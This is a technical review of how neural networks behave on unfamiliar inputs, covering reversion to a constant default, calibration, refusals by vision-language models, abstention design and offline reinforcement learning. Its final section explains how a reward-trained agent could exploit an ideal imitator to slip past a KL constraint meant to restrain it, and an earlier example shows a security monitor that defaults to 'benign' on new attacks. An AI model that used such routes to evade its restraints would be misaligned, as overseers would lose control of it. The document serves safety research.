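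For the last column, Hein and colleagues started from noise images and searched for small changes that would raise the network's confidence. The search took 200 steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results still looked like noise, but average confidence rounded to 100.0% for all four networks. So inputs that produce extreme confidence can lie close to images on which the digit network averaged only 46.3% confidence. Such inputs are rare enough among random images to leave the average low, but an attacker can easily find them with a search.

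### What training on noise changed

Hein and colleagues then tried to teach the networks to be unsure. In the simpler of two methods, half of each training batch consisted of noise, and the loss included a penalty for confidence on it. The second method applied the penalty to the worst case near each noise image. With $p_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$ on input $x$, its loss was

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty\le 0.3}\ \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big].$$

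The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the training images. In the second, $z$ is a noise image and $u$ is any image within 0.3 of $z$ at every pixel. The penalty is lowest when all classes have equal probability, so this training makes equal probabilities the fallback output, which may differ from the OCS.

Both methods lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. On adversarial noise, the simpler method left confidence at 98.5%, while the worst-case method reduced it to 11.2%. Neither method had much effect on accuracy or on confidence on CIFAR-10 images.

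The benefit extended to some images that were absent from training. With the worst-case method, confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but on photographs from CIFAR-100, which are much more like the training images, it stayed at 76.4%. It also barely changed on classroom photographs and a selection of ImageNet images. The digit network's confidence similarly fell from 65.4% to 23.9% on pictures of clothing, but only from 82.1% to 75.2% on handwritten letters.

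Training on noise therefore helped least with unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. These images are probably a bigger practical problem than noise, because a deployed classifier is more likely to receive a photograph of an unknown object than random pixels.

### Calibration as images degrade

Corrupted photographs keep their correct labels, so researchers can compare confidence with accuracy as the damage increases and test how completely a network reverts to the OCS. A network that had reverted fully on badly damaged CIFAR-10 images would have 10% confidence and about 10% accuracy, so it would be well calibrated even though its answers were no better than guessing. If calibration error rises with damage because of overconfidence, confidence is falling more slowly than accuracy, or not at all.

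In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as corruption increased, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median calibration error across the corrupted sets was 0.127 and the upper quartile was 0.288. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images reduced the upper quartile to 0.180, and averaging the predictions of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks reduced it to 0.110.

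The same study has some evidence from a text experiment that avoids the filtering problem in the Amazon test. The researchers trained a small recurrent network on ten newsgroup topics, then gave it posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. With most methods, the predictions were most spread out on the unrelated sentences, less so on the new topics and least on the familiar ones. Reversion would produce this ordering, but the result does not show that the outputs approached the OCS in particular.

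Later image models stayed better calibrated as inputs became stranger. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Calibration worsened more slowly under corruption in two families that do not use convolutions, including the Vision Transformer, and larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones. Most models were still slightly overconfident on familiar images and became more so as the images moved further from the training data.

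One family's calibration seemed to improve as the images became more corrupted. It was underconfident on clean images, and the usual drift toward overconfidence cancelled part of that error. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the underconfidence came from label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others. They thought such a model was just biased toward a particular amount of corruption. When they corrected each model's confidence on clean images, calibration error rose with corruption in every family.

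This is a reason for caution about the newer underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues studied, whose calibration also improved under corruption. One of them, ConvNeXt, remained underconfident under severe shifts. But correcting the underconfidence of another, EVA, on clean images raised its calibration error by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption. And when the researchers fine-tuned ConvNeXt and a third model, BEiT, on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose along with classification error. The improvement on everyday photographs seems to depend on how the models were trained, and it did not occur in this medical task.

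Recent satellite models do worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into features for a small classifier. About half were trained on satellite or aerial images, and most of the rest on everyday photographs. When the researchers added simulated cloud to the test images, average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, and almost every model became overconfident. Calibration error at the highest level ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

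Lehmann and colleagues also measured how far each corrupted image's features had moved from those of the clean version, and whether confidence fell as that distance grew. Strong reversion should produce a clearly negative correlation between distance and confidence. The correlation averaged −0.17 for the encoders trained on everyday photographs and −0.07 for the satellite encoders. The satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption, even though they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. This is probably because their training rewarded features that stay stable when the image is disturbed, so the classifier received fairly normal features even when the scene was badly obscured.

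Ensembles did not fix this, but Lehmann and colleagues averaged five small classifiers that all used the same fixed encoder, whereas the 2019 test by Ovadia and colleagues averaged ten complete networks. If the shared encoder produces misleading features, all five classifiers receive them. A more elaborate probabilistic classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

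### Models that answer questions about images

Large multimodal models take a written question along with images, and sometimes sound or video, and reply in text. Their training data are too varied for anyone to write down a single OCS, so researchers measure token probabilities, stated confidence and refusals instead.

Token probabilities tend to fall as inputs are corrupted, but too slowly. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupted up to three kinds of input. When models answered directly, their confidence declined much less than their accuracy. The two models whose confidence fell most were still 76% and 68% confident with all three inputs corrupted. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, confidence stayed at or near 100% at every level of corruption in six of the eight. A model conditions its answer on its written reasoning, so it can give the answer a probability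 near 100% even if that reasoning rests on a ruined image.

Stated confidence has a similar problem. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) had four models rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Corrupting the text, images and sound together raised the share of wrong answers rated "high" from 17% to 32%.

Removing the image altogether is a more extreme test, and results vary greatly between models. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open models questions with blanked-out images. The Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%. But in *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which supplied no image, Qwen3-VL-32B refused none of 1,300 questions. Gemma-4-31B refused 593 of the 600 questions about consistency and spatial reasoning but only 21 of the 700 counting questions. Whether a model refuses evidently depends on the kind of question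 and perhaps on whether the image is blanked out or absent.

Models do not always grow more cautious as they lose information, and can be more cautious with a visibly damaged image than with none. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "unknown" option to each question. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose it 81% of the time when the image had heavy noise, 5% when it was heavily blackened and never when there was no image. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model behaved similarly, and three smaller models almost never chose the option.

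Training can make refusal more common. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered about 73–75% of questions accompanied by a plain black, white or grey image or by noise. When the correct image was replaced with a wrong one of a similar kind, the original model switched from answering to declining in only 1% of cases and gave a different answer in 87%, so its output mostly followed the wrong image. After training, it switched to declining in 56%.

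Some medical models fall back on a constant answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), researchers replaced every chest X-ray with the same noise image or the same photograph of a cat. Several models that normally used the X-ray then said "No" whenever they answered a question about whether an abnormality or other finding was present. Gemma-4-26B often declined instead, responding 1,562 times that it could not answer because there was no chest in the picture. As in the earlier example of the mostly healthy scans, a constant "No" means a missed diagnosis for any patient who is ill.

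## Why outputs fall back, and when they do not

Kang and colleagues explain reversion as a loss of signal inside the network. Training tunes each layer's weights to a few patterns of activity in the previous layer. Familiar inputs produce these patterns. A strange input mostly produces other patterns, so each layer passes on less of it, and by the last layers little remains that depends on the input. The output then comes mainly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of its input. In the networks the researchers examined, these constants alone gave roughly the optimal constant solution (OCS).

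Suppose each of three layers passes on 90% of the signal from a familiar input and 30% from an unfamiliar one. After all three, about 73% of the familiar signal and 3% of the unfamiliar signal remain.

If the final biases of the earlier classifier of cats, dogs and foxes are the logarithms of the class shares (−0.36, −1.61 and −2.30), then with no signal the softmax gives 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox. A clear photograph of a fox might add 6 to the fox logit, which makes "fox" 98% likely. If damage to the photograph cut that signal to a tenth, it would add only 0.6, and the output would be 65% cat, 18% dog and 17% fox.

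In a layer with many units, activity can easily miss the directions that matter. A random pattern of activity across 1,000 units has, on average, 1% of its squared length along any ten chosen directions, compared with 50% across 20 units. Strange inputs do not produce random patterns, but this is one reason to expect reversion mainly when inputs are high-dimensional, as the hypothesis specifies.

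### Measuring the signal

Kang and colleagues looked for this loss of signal in a four-layer digit classifier, which they tested on rotated digits, and a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, which they tested on noisy photographs. At each layer $i$, they multiplied the incoming activations $\phi_i(x)$ by the layer's weights $W_i$ and compared the average squared length of the result on strange and familiar inputs:

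$$R_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\lVert W_i\phi_i(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\lVert W_i\phi_i(x)\rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the unfamiliar inputs produce as strong a signal as the familiar ones. In the later layers, the ratio fell steadily as rotation or noise increased, and it fell more in deeper layers.

A signal can weaken for reasons unrelated to direction. For example, a dim photograph might weaken all the activations equally. The researchers therefore also identified the directions that one layer's weights amplify most and measured what share of the activations' squared length lay along them. This share fell as the inputs became less like the training data, as the explanation requires.

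They set the weighted signal at one of the last layers to zero and ran the rest of the network to see what the constants produce on their own. The output closely matched the OCS for both a cross-entropy classifier and a network trained with squared error to predict rewards. The reward network's OCS is well away from zero for every class, so small biases cannot explain the match. Real inputs do not reduce the signal to exactly zero, so this experiment shows where an output would end up if the signal vanished. The other two experiments show only that the signal weakens.

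The same trends appeared in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renderings, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. They can appear even with layer normalisation, which resets the length of the activations, because the weights that follow can still respond weakly to a vector of normal length if it is poorly aligned with them.

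### What the theory proves

Kang and colleagues also proved three results about an idealised network that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled −1 and +1, by the sign of its single output. An example's margin is its label times the output, so a large positive margin means a strong, correct answer.

One result is that features must be large on familiar data. If every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$, the network's output on each one has size at least $\gamma$. The layers after layer $j$ can stretch a vector by at most a factor $C_0$, so the features at layer $j$ must have length at least $\gamma/C_0$. For example, if the outputs are at least 2 and the maximum stretch is 4, the features have length at least 0.5. For new inputs from the training distribution, the guarantee applies to the average length and is weaker by an amount that shrinks as the training set grows.

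The next result concerns strange inputs. Earlier work had shown that long training pushes such networks toward the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. Kang and colleagues show that if the network has more layers and units than it needs, and training finds the best solution of this kind, every weight matrix is close to rank one. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction and ignores everything perpendicular to it. If the features of strange inputs at any layer have an average length of at most $\epsilon$ along that layer's direction, then, for a network with $L$ layers,

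$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}|f(x)|\ \lesssim\ C_0\left(\epsilon+c^{1/L}\sqrt{\tfrac{L+1}{L}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. This bound is weaker than the paper's description of a collapse suggests. The second term approaches 1 as layers are added, and the training outputs themselves need only be as large as 1, so the bound does not force the outputs on strange inputs to be smaller. An earlier line of the proof has a tighter term, $\sqrt{c^{2/L}(L+1)/L-1}$, which does shrink to zero. With $c=2$ it is 0.51 for 10 layers and 0.16 for 100, so even this version gives a strong guarantee only for very deep networks.

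The theorem also assumes its most important step, that unfamiliar inputs miss the narrow direction. The researchers hypothesise that these inputs usually do, because training never optimises the network on them.

The last result is for a network with a single bias added to its output. It shows that training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, which are the training examples with the smallest margin and roughly the hardest ones. If nine of ten margin points are labelled +1, the sum is 8 and the bias favours +1. If the margin points are instead split five and five, the bias is zero and the network falls back to even odds, even if 90% of the whole training set is labelled +1 and the OCS therefore favours +1. The fallback resembles the OCS only if the margin points have about the same mix of labels as the rest of the training set. The proof does not establish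 this, and a rare class could easily be over-represented among the margin points.

Deployed networks differ greatly from this setting. The proofs cover ReLU networks without biases, apart from an output bias in the last result, whereas the proposed mechanism relies on biases accumulating over many layers. The proofs also assume infinitely small training steps and a training loss that falls to zero, while a large language model usually finishes training with a loss well above zero. Rank one is possible only because there are two classes, since a network that keeps ten classes equally far apart in its last layer needs nine directions there.

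Finally, the proofs limit inputs to a length of at most 1, which excludes the endless rays in the theorem by Hein and colleagues.

### Two cases where outputs moved away

Kang and colleagues reported two exceptions to reversion, and in both the signal grew. One was digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss. The classifier's outputs were further from the OCS on these digits than on ordinary ones, and the activations were larger at every layer. The researchers suggest that the attack pushes an input toward the directions the weights respond to.

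A single unit shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it receives the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.1 changes the unit's total by 3.9 if the signs of the changes match those of the weights, but typically by about 0.14 if the signs are random. Both changes move the image equally far from the original, but only the first is aligned with the weights.

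The other exception was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces weakened the activations in an internal layer and moved the outputs toward the OCS. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, strengthened the activations and moved the outputs away from the OCS, and the predicted ages rose. Kang and colleagues are unsure why, but they suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The higher ages fit this idea but don't confirm it. One could test it directly by training a network on the same faces for a task in which skin texture is irrelevant, but the paper reports no such test.

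### Why both results can be true

The strength of the signal depends on both the direction and the length of the activation vector. In most reversion experiments, the direction changes, but the limited range of pixel values restricts the length. In Hein and colleagues' theorem, the length can grow without limit.

The simplest case is a ReLU network with no biases. Multiplying its input by 100 multiplies every activation and the output by 100, and leaves their directions unchanged. Suppose a familiar input of length 1 has an overlap of 0.9 with the important directions and so gives a signal of 0.9, while a strange input of the same length has an overlap of 0.05 and gives a signal of 0.05. Multiplying the strange input by 100 raises its signal to 5, more than five times the familiar input's.

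Ordinary networks have biases, but far enough from the training data these are negligible next to the growing activations. Poor overlap therefore only delays the rise in confidence, unless the growing part of the signal has no overlap with the final weights. Hein and colleagues' assumption about identical rows rules out that case.

This suggests an explanation for both results: a network answers confidently when an unfamiliar input still activates features it has learned, and falls back on its default output when the input does not. The main test cases fit this explanation.

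| Input | Signal inside the network | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Any typical input scaled up without limit | Grows with distance | One class approaches 100% |
| Blurred faces | Weakens | Moves toward the OCS |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 photographs | Weakens in later layers | Moves toward the OCS |
| Faces with impulse noise | Strengthens | Moves away from the OCS |
| Adversarial digits | Strengthens at every layer | Moves away from the OCS |

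Noise makes outputs fall back in some cases but not in others, so the type of corruption is a poor guide to how a network will respond. The response depends on which features of the input the network has learned to use.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a stronger signal will usually move the output away from the constant, whatever caused the signal. Predicting which inputs will excite learned features before running the network is much harder, and the explanation for the impulse noise came only after the result. The account does make one useful prediction, that photographs of unknown objects should often get confident answers. A wolf has fur, ears and four legs, so a network trained on dogs will probably respond strongly to it. This would explain why training on noise did so little to lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs in Hein and colleagues' experiments.

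### Later tests of the feature-norm explanation

Researchers working on OOD detection had noticed weaker features on unfamiliar inputs before Kang and colleagues proposed their mechanism. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) cites earlier reports that feature norms are lower for unseen images and that, in face recognition, they reflect image quality. Its own detector uses distorted versions of familiar images to choose which block of layers to measure.

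*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence that the effect comes from training. An 18-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 several times with different labels. When every image had the same label, the network had nothing to tell apart, and the feature norm did not separate strange images from training images. With random labels, the norm separated strange images from the training images but not from new CIFAR-10 images. It separated them from new CIFAR-10 images only when training images that shared a label also had related content. The features therefore seem to become stronger along whatever directions the network uses to tell its training images apart, and new images have a larger norm only if they share those features.

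Park and colleagues also explain the norm in another way. The logits are a matrix of coefficients times the features, and replacing each coefficient with +1 or −1 gives a cruder, hidden classifier. Its largest possible logit is the sum of the features' absolute values, reached when the signs of the coefficients match the pattern of active units. The feature norm therefore measures the hidden classifier's confidence. This explains why norms and confidence rise and fall together, but they rely on earlier theory for the claim that confidence is lower on strange inputs.

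Larger modern networks are a problem for the simplest version of the explanation. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) measured features just before the final layer in a range of publicly available ImageNet models. Natural images of unfamiliar objects tended to produce larger feature norms than ImageNet images, while noise and other simple synthetic images often produced small ones. Müller and Hein argue that the earlier findings came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

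This does not directly contradict Kang and colleagues, who measured the signal after multiplying by the weights. A long feature vector can still have only a small component in the directions that the next layer uses. But many of the unfamiliar images did produce confident answers. With the confidence cut-off set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, three of the models also accepted 41%, 48% and 61% of the images in NINCO, a dataset of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

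Theoretical work on forgetting has reproduced part of the mechanism. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, studied networks that learn one set of classes after another. They define a class as OOD if its average features are perpendicular to the space spanned by the average features of the classes in training. Late in training, learning changes the features only within that space. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, gradually removes whatever lies outside it. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the average features of an OOD class after $t$ further steps are

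$$\mu(t)=(1-\eta\lambda)^{t}\,\mu(0).$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00001, 37% of the average remains after 100,000 steps and less than 1% after 500,000. Hein and colleagues had used weight decay in all their networks because it was already known to reduce overconfidence.

The definition assumes that the features of unfamiliar classes lie outside the space, and Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100. The average features of classes the network had never seen had almost no component in the space. For earlier classes, this component fell to the same level soon after training moved on to new ones. However, only the class average decays. Individual images remain spread around it, and the spread depends on how large the features of the current classes are. Some images can therefore still produce strong signals, which is consistent with the many confident errors that remain when average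 confidence falls.

For language models, the closest evidence concerns how activity is distributed across units. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, examined the last internal vector $h$ that a model computes before producing its answer. They measured the share of its squared length in the largest 10% of its entries:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{top }10\%}h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

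On average, this share rose when mathematics problems were harder, when multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, and when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. In a small transformer trained from scratch, activity on material the model had mastered first became more concentrated and later spread out again, while activity on unfamiliar combinations of rules stayed more concentrated.

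These results suggest that language models process familiar material differently, but they do not test the shrinking-signal mechanism. $S$ cannot detect a uniform shrinking of $h$, since halving every entry leaves it unchanged, and a hard problem is not necessarily unfamiliar. Jin and colleagues also did not measure whether outputs moved toward a constant. The pattern may not be general, since Park and colleagues found that familiar images activated fewer units in an image classifier than unfamiliar ones did.

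### Architecture, and defaults that look plausible

Rocha and colleagues argue that Kang and colleagues' result and the divergence of ReLU networks both hold, but for different types of network. A softmax keeps outputs between 0 and 1, normalisation limits the size of activations, and high-dimensional inputs can push features into a region where the biases dominate. A regression network with few inputs and no normalisation has none of these restraints, so its output can grow without limit.

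Architecture determines which extremes are possible, but it cannot fully explain whether outputs fall back. Hein and colleagues' theorem on overconfidence concerns softmax classifiers. Kang and colleagues found that the signal also weakened in networks without normalisation, and the same age-prediction network moved toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) on blurred faces and away from it on noisy ones.

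Rocha and colleagues add that falling back to a constant is as much a failure as diverging, because the network doesn't compute the true relationship in either case. They think the constant may be more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value. An age estimate of 400 is obviously wrong, but an estimate of 40 for a badly blurred face looks reasonable unless the network also outputs a measure of uncertainty.

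Weak features can mislead automatic checks as well. A common OOD detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from each training class's cluster, adjusted for the clusters' spread. Müller and Hein found that, in one large image model, this detector classified all features near zero as familiar. Halving the features of the unfamiliar images made it accept all of them, and doubling the features made it reject all of them. In three models, the detector failed on 5, 10 and 14 of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 before measuring the distance eliminated all of these failures.

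## When the fallback action is cautious

A network can revert reliably to its optimal constant solution (OCS) and still produce reckless decisions, because the OCS depends on what the network learned to predict and how mistakes were penalized in training. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which an agent either assigns a CIFAR-10 photograph to one of ten classes or abstains. It gains 1 point for the right class, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining.

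### Two agents with different defaults

For each photograph, the first agent's network estimates the reward for each of the eleven possible actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The network trains on squared error, so its OCS is the average reward of each action. Any given class is right for one photograph in ten, so naming it gives an average reward of $0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$, while abstaining always gives 0. If the estimates reverted completely to the OCS, the agent would therefore abstain.

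The second agent is an ordinary classifier, trained with cross-entropy to predict which action is best. The best action for every training photograph is to name the correct class, so abstaining never appears among the labels and has zero probability in the OCS. If this agent reverted completely to the OCS, it would pick one of ten equally likely classes and lose an average of 3.5 points per photograph.

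The results matched these predictions. As Kang and colleagues added noise to photographs of automobiles, the reward predictor abstained more often. They repeated the comparison on three of their other image datasets. The two agents earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the classifier almost never abstained, and its rewards fell further below the reward predictor's.

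The rewards also determine how sure an agent should be before it answers. Under the rule Wang and colleagues used for language models, a penalty of 4 gives a threshold of $4/(1+4)$, or 80%.

The agent can start abstaining when the reward predictor has reverted only part of the way. If the predictor's estimate for the right class starts at 1 and falls toward −3.5, it drops below zero after 22% of that distance, and the agent abstains from then on. With a penalty of 1 instead of 4, the expected reward for naming a class without using the input would be −0.8, and the estimate would have to fall 56% of the way there before the agent abstained. With a penalty of 0.1, naming a class without using the input would be worth slightly more than abstaining, so even complete reversion would not make the agent abstain.

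The comparison was somewhat unfair to the classifier, which had no rule for turning low confidence into abstention. Kang and colleagues also tested a classifier that abstained when its confidence fell below the best possible threshold. They had recalibrated its probabilities on the unfamiliar test images, which a real system could not do, so its score is an upper limit. The reward predictor came much closer to this limit than the ordinary classifier did. However, they did not test the obvious alternative, an ordinary classifier that abstains below 80% confidence and isn't tuned on the test images. Such a classifier might do well on noisy cars, but the CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested averaged 80.0% confidence on house numbers, so with that rule it would probably have answered on many of them.

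The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training target determines the default, but weaker evidence that predicting rewards is the best way to get an agent to abstain. Kang and colleagues say that better methods probably exist.

The figure of −3.5 also depends on the training data, which had a score for every class on every photograph. Records of real decisions usually contain only the actions people took. If the records came from experts who named the right class 95% of the time, the same rewards would give an average of $0.95-0.05\times 4=+0.75$ for naming a class. A reward predictor that reverted to this average would answer every time.

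Kang and colleagues presented earlier versions of the work at workshops in 2023 as *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* and *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. In both abstracts, they described the constant as a more cautious prediction for many common losses. They replaced "cautiously" with "predictably" in the final paper's title and dropped that description from its abstract. The later wording fits the abstention results better because both agents moved toward a predictable default, but only one default was cautious.

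### Defaults that favour going ahead

A default can easily be incautious, as two invented cases show. In the first, a security monitor labels computer activity as benign or malicious, and 99% of its training examples are benign. If it reverted completely to the base rates in its training data when it met a new kind of attack, it would be 99% confident that the attack was benign, as in the earlier example of the mostly healthy scans. An abstention option scored like the one above would not help, because guessing "benign" without using the input would have an expected score of $0.99-0.01\times 4=0.95$ points.

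*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) reports a similar bias in real detectors. Detectors trained on unbalanced classes tend to mistake unfamiliar inputs for members of the most common classes and to reject examples of rare classes as unfamiliar.

A designer can change the monitor's default by weighting the loss or by changing the rule that reads the network's output. If the loss counts each malicious example 99 times as much as a benign one, the OCS becomes 50% for each label, which is as uncertain as a two-class output can be. Changing the rule leaves the network as it is. With a 1% chance of an attack, raising an alarm is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the same output of 99% "benign" could lead to an alarm or to nothing, depending on how the rule weighs the two errors.

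In the second invented case, an agent works on tasks and can stop at any time. It earns 1 point for finishing without harm, 0 for stopping, and loses 20 points if it causes harm. During training, going ahead leads to harm 1% of the time. An agent that could not see its situation at all would do best by going ahead, with an expected reward of

$$0.99\times 1-0.01\times 20=+0.79.$$

Suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar setting where going ahead leads to harm 30% of the time. If its estimates revert to the training average, its estimated reward is still 0.79 points, so it goes ahead. Its real expected reward is $0.7\times 1-0.3\times 20=-5.3$. The estimate is correct on average for the training distribution, but the agent loses points because it applies that estimate where the risk is 30 times higher.

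With these rewards, stopping is the better choice when the agent can't judge the risk only if going ahead causes harm more than about 4.8% of the time. Raising the penalty for harm above 99 points would also make stopping the default, even at the original 1% rate, and the agent could still go ahead wherever it recognised that the risk was low. Kang and colleagues recommend this general approach of designing the loss so that the OCS matches the action a careful person would want. This requires the designer to know in advance which action is careful in situations nobody has foreseen.

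Stopping is also not always worth 0. If an agent leaves a database half converted and loses 10 points for the damage, stopping is worse than going ahead, even at a 30% risk of harm. An agent that abstains on every unfamiliar input will also miss some questions it could have answered. Rocha and colleagues built a test in which the training data and the right rule were together enough to determine the answers to 56.3% of the queries far from the data. Distance-based uncertainty measures rated exactly those queries as the most doubtful.

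A policy that is as uncertain as possible is not necessarily cautious. When a classifier gives every class the same probability, its user can see that it is uncertain, but a policy that gives every action the same probability acts at random. *XQCfD* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, uses this default on purpose. Its policy network starts by imitating an expert but returns by design to equal action probabilities in unfamiliar states, so that the agent explores them during further training instead of repeating poor actions. Random actions are sensible for a simulated robot but would be dangerous for a car on a public road.

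In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that reinforcement learning agents may act randomly or with a bias in unfamiliar states. They leave the trained policy unchanged and add a gate, which runs the policy network 100 times on the same observation with some of its units switched off at random. If the action probabilities are too uncertain, the system queries a language model for advice. They tested this on FrozenLake, a grid game where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The gate brought no improvement on maps of the size used in training, but in transfer tasks the combined system reached a reward of 0.95, where 1 means reaching the goal every time. The system's caution comes from the gate and its threshold, which the designers had to add and tune.

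### Choosing the highest estimate

The abstention task ends after one decision. Kang and colleagues left open what happens in problems with several steps, where an agent often chooses by comparing estimates of long-term reward. The estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is a Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$. Q-learning trains a network to match the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

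The maximum in this formula biases the estimates upward. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The ten estimates will average about 0, but the highest will be about 1.5 on average. That overestimate then becomes part of the training target for the previous state, where the network takes another maximum. If the same happened at every step with $\gamma=0.99$, the accumulated error would level off at about 152.

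Reversion gives little protection against this. If nine of the ten estimates fall back to a low average and one does not, the agent chooses the action with that estimate. The OCS is also less well defined than in ordinary classification, because the targets include the network's own estimates and change with them.

An agent that can try its chosen action will find out that the estimate was too high. An agent that learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, a setting called offline reinforcement learning, has no such check on actions missing from the log. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained agents on logs from a simulated hopping robot and compared each agent's predicted reward with what it earned. One standard precaution is to train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates. On one log, the lowest estimate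 was still about 26 trillion points too high with two networks and 885,000 points too high with twenty.

Their own method adds a term to the loss that pushes Q-values down for the actions the agent currently favours and up for the actions in the log:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the log, $\mu$ is a distribution that concentrates on actions with high estimates, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two parts largely cancel for a favoured action that is common in the log, but if the action is missing from the log, only the part that lowers its estimate remains. On the same log, the resulting estimate was 7.5 points too low. Kumar and colleagues proved for simplified settings that the expected value of the agent's policy under these estimates does not exceed its true value, provided $\alpha$ is large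 enough, but they left the case of deep networks open.

A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows how the errors can affect decisions. An agent trained by the plain method for 200 rounds achieved 24.7% of the best possible value, while two methods that hold down the estimates of unfamiliar actions achieved about 92%. The survey warns that too strong a penalty can leave the agent merely copying the logged actions in most states, and that the right strength varies by orders of magnitude between problems. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, says that a version that only pushes estimates down tends to make them far too low. In Kumar and colleagues' test, that version's estimates were 157 points too low.

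"Conservative" here means that the penalty keeps an agent close to the actions in its log, so an agent trained on the records of reckless drivers will tend to avoid driving slowly. The penalty also applies only in states that the log contains. Kumar and colleagues note that the trained agent may still meet unfamiliar states in use. In those states, its estimates are again untested extrapolations by a neural network.

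### Copying a careful demonstrator

An agent trained to imitate careful people may not be careful in unfamiliar situations. If it is trained with cross-entropy, its optimal constant solution (OCS) is the demonstrator's average mix of actions. If a driver braked in 3% of the recorded moments, an imitator that reverted completely to the OCS would brake 3% of the time, even in a strange situation where the driver would certainly have braked.

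Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a further problem with using an imitator to restrain another agent. Developers often train an agent for reward while limiting how far its behaviour may move from an imitator's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence described earlier. The limit is meant to keep the agent from doing anything the human demonstrators would not do. The researchers ask what happens if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and gives more weight to simpler ones.

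Take any hypothesis $\nu$ about how the demonstrators behave, and an event $E$ that has never happened. There is a second hypothesis $\nu'$, under which they behave exactly as in $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then switch to pursuing the agent's reward at any cost. Describing $\nu'$ takes some extra instructions. If these are $\Delta$ bits long, the weights satisfy

$$w(\nu')\ge 2^{-\Delta}\,w(\nu).$$

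The two hypotheses make identical predictions about everything before $E$, so past data cannot change the ratio of their weights. An imitator in a new situation therefore has to assign some probability to acts its demonstrators would never commit.

With $\Delta=20$, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first, so an imitator acting alone would almost never follow it. But an agent trained for reward can seek it out, and doing so adds only about 20 bits to the KL divergence, once. After that, the imitator itself predicts the reward-seeking behaviour, so continuing it adds almost no further divergence. This holds even if the demonstrators would have stopped and asked for help as soon as $E$ happened.

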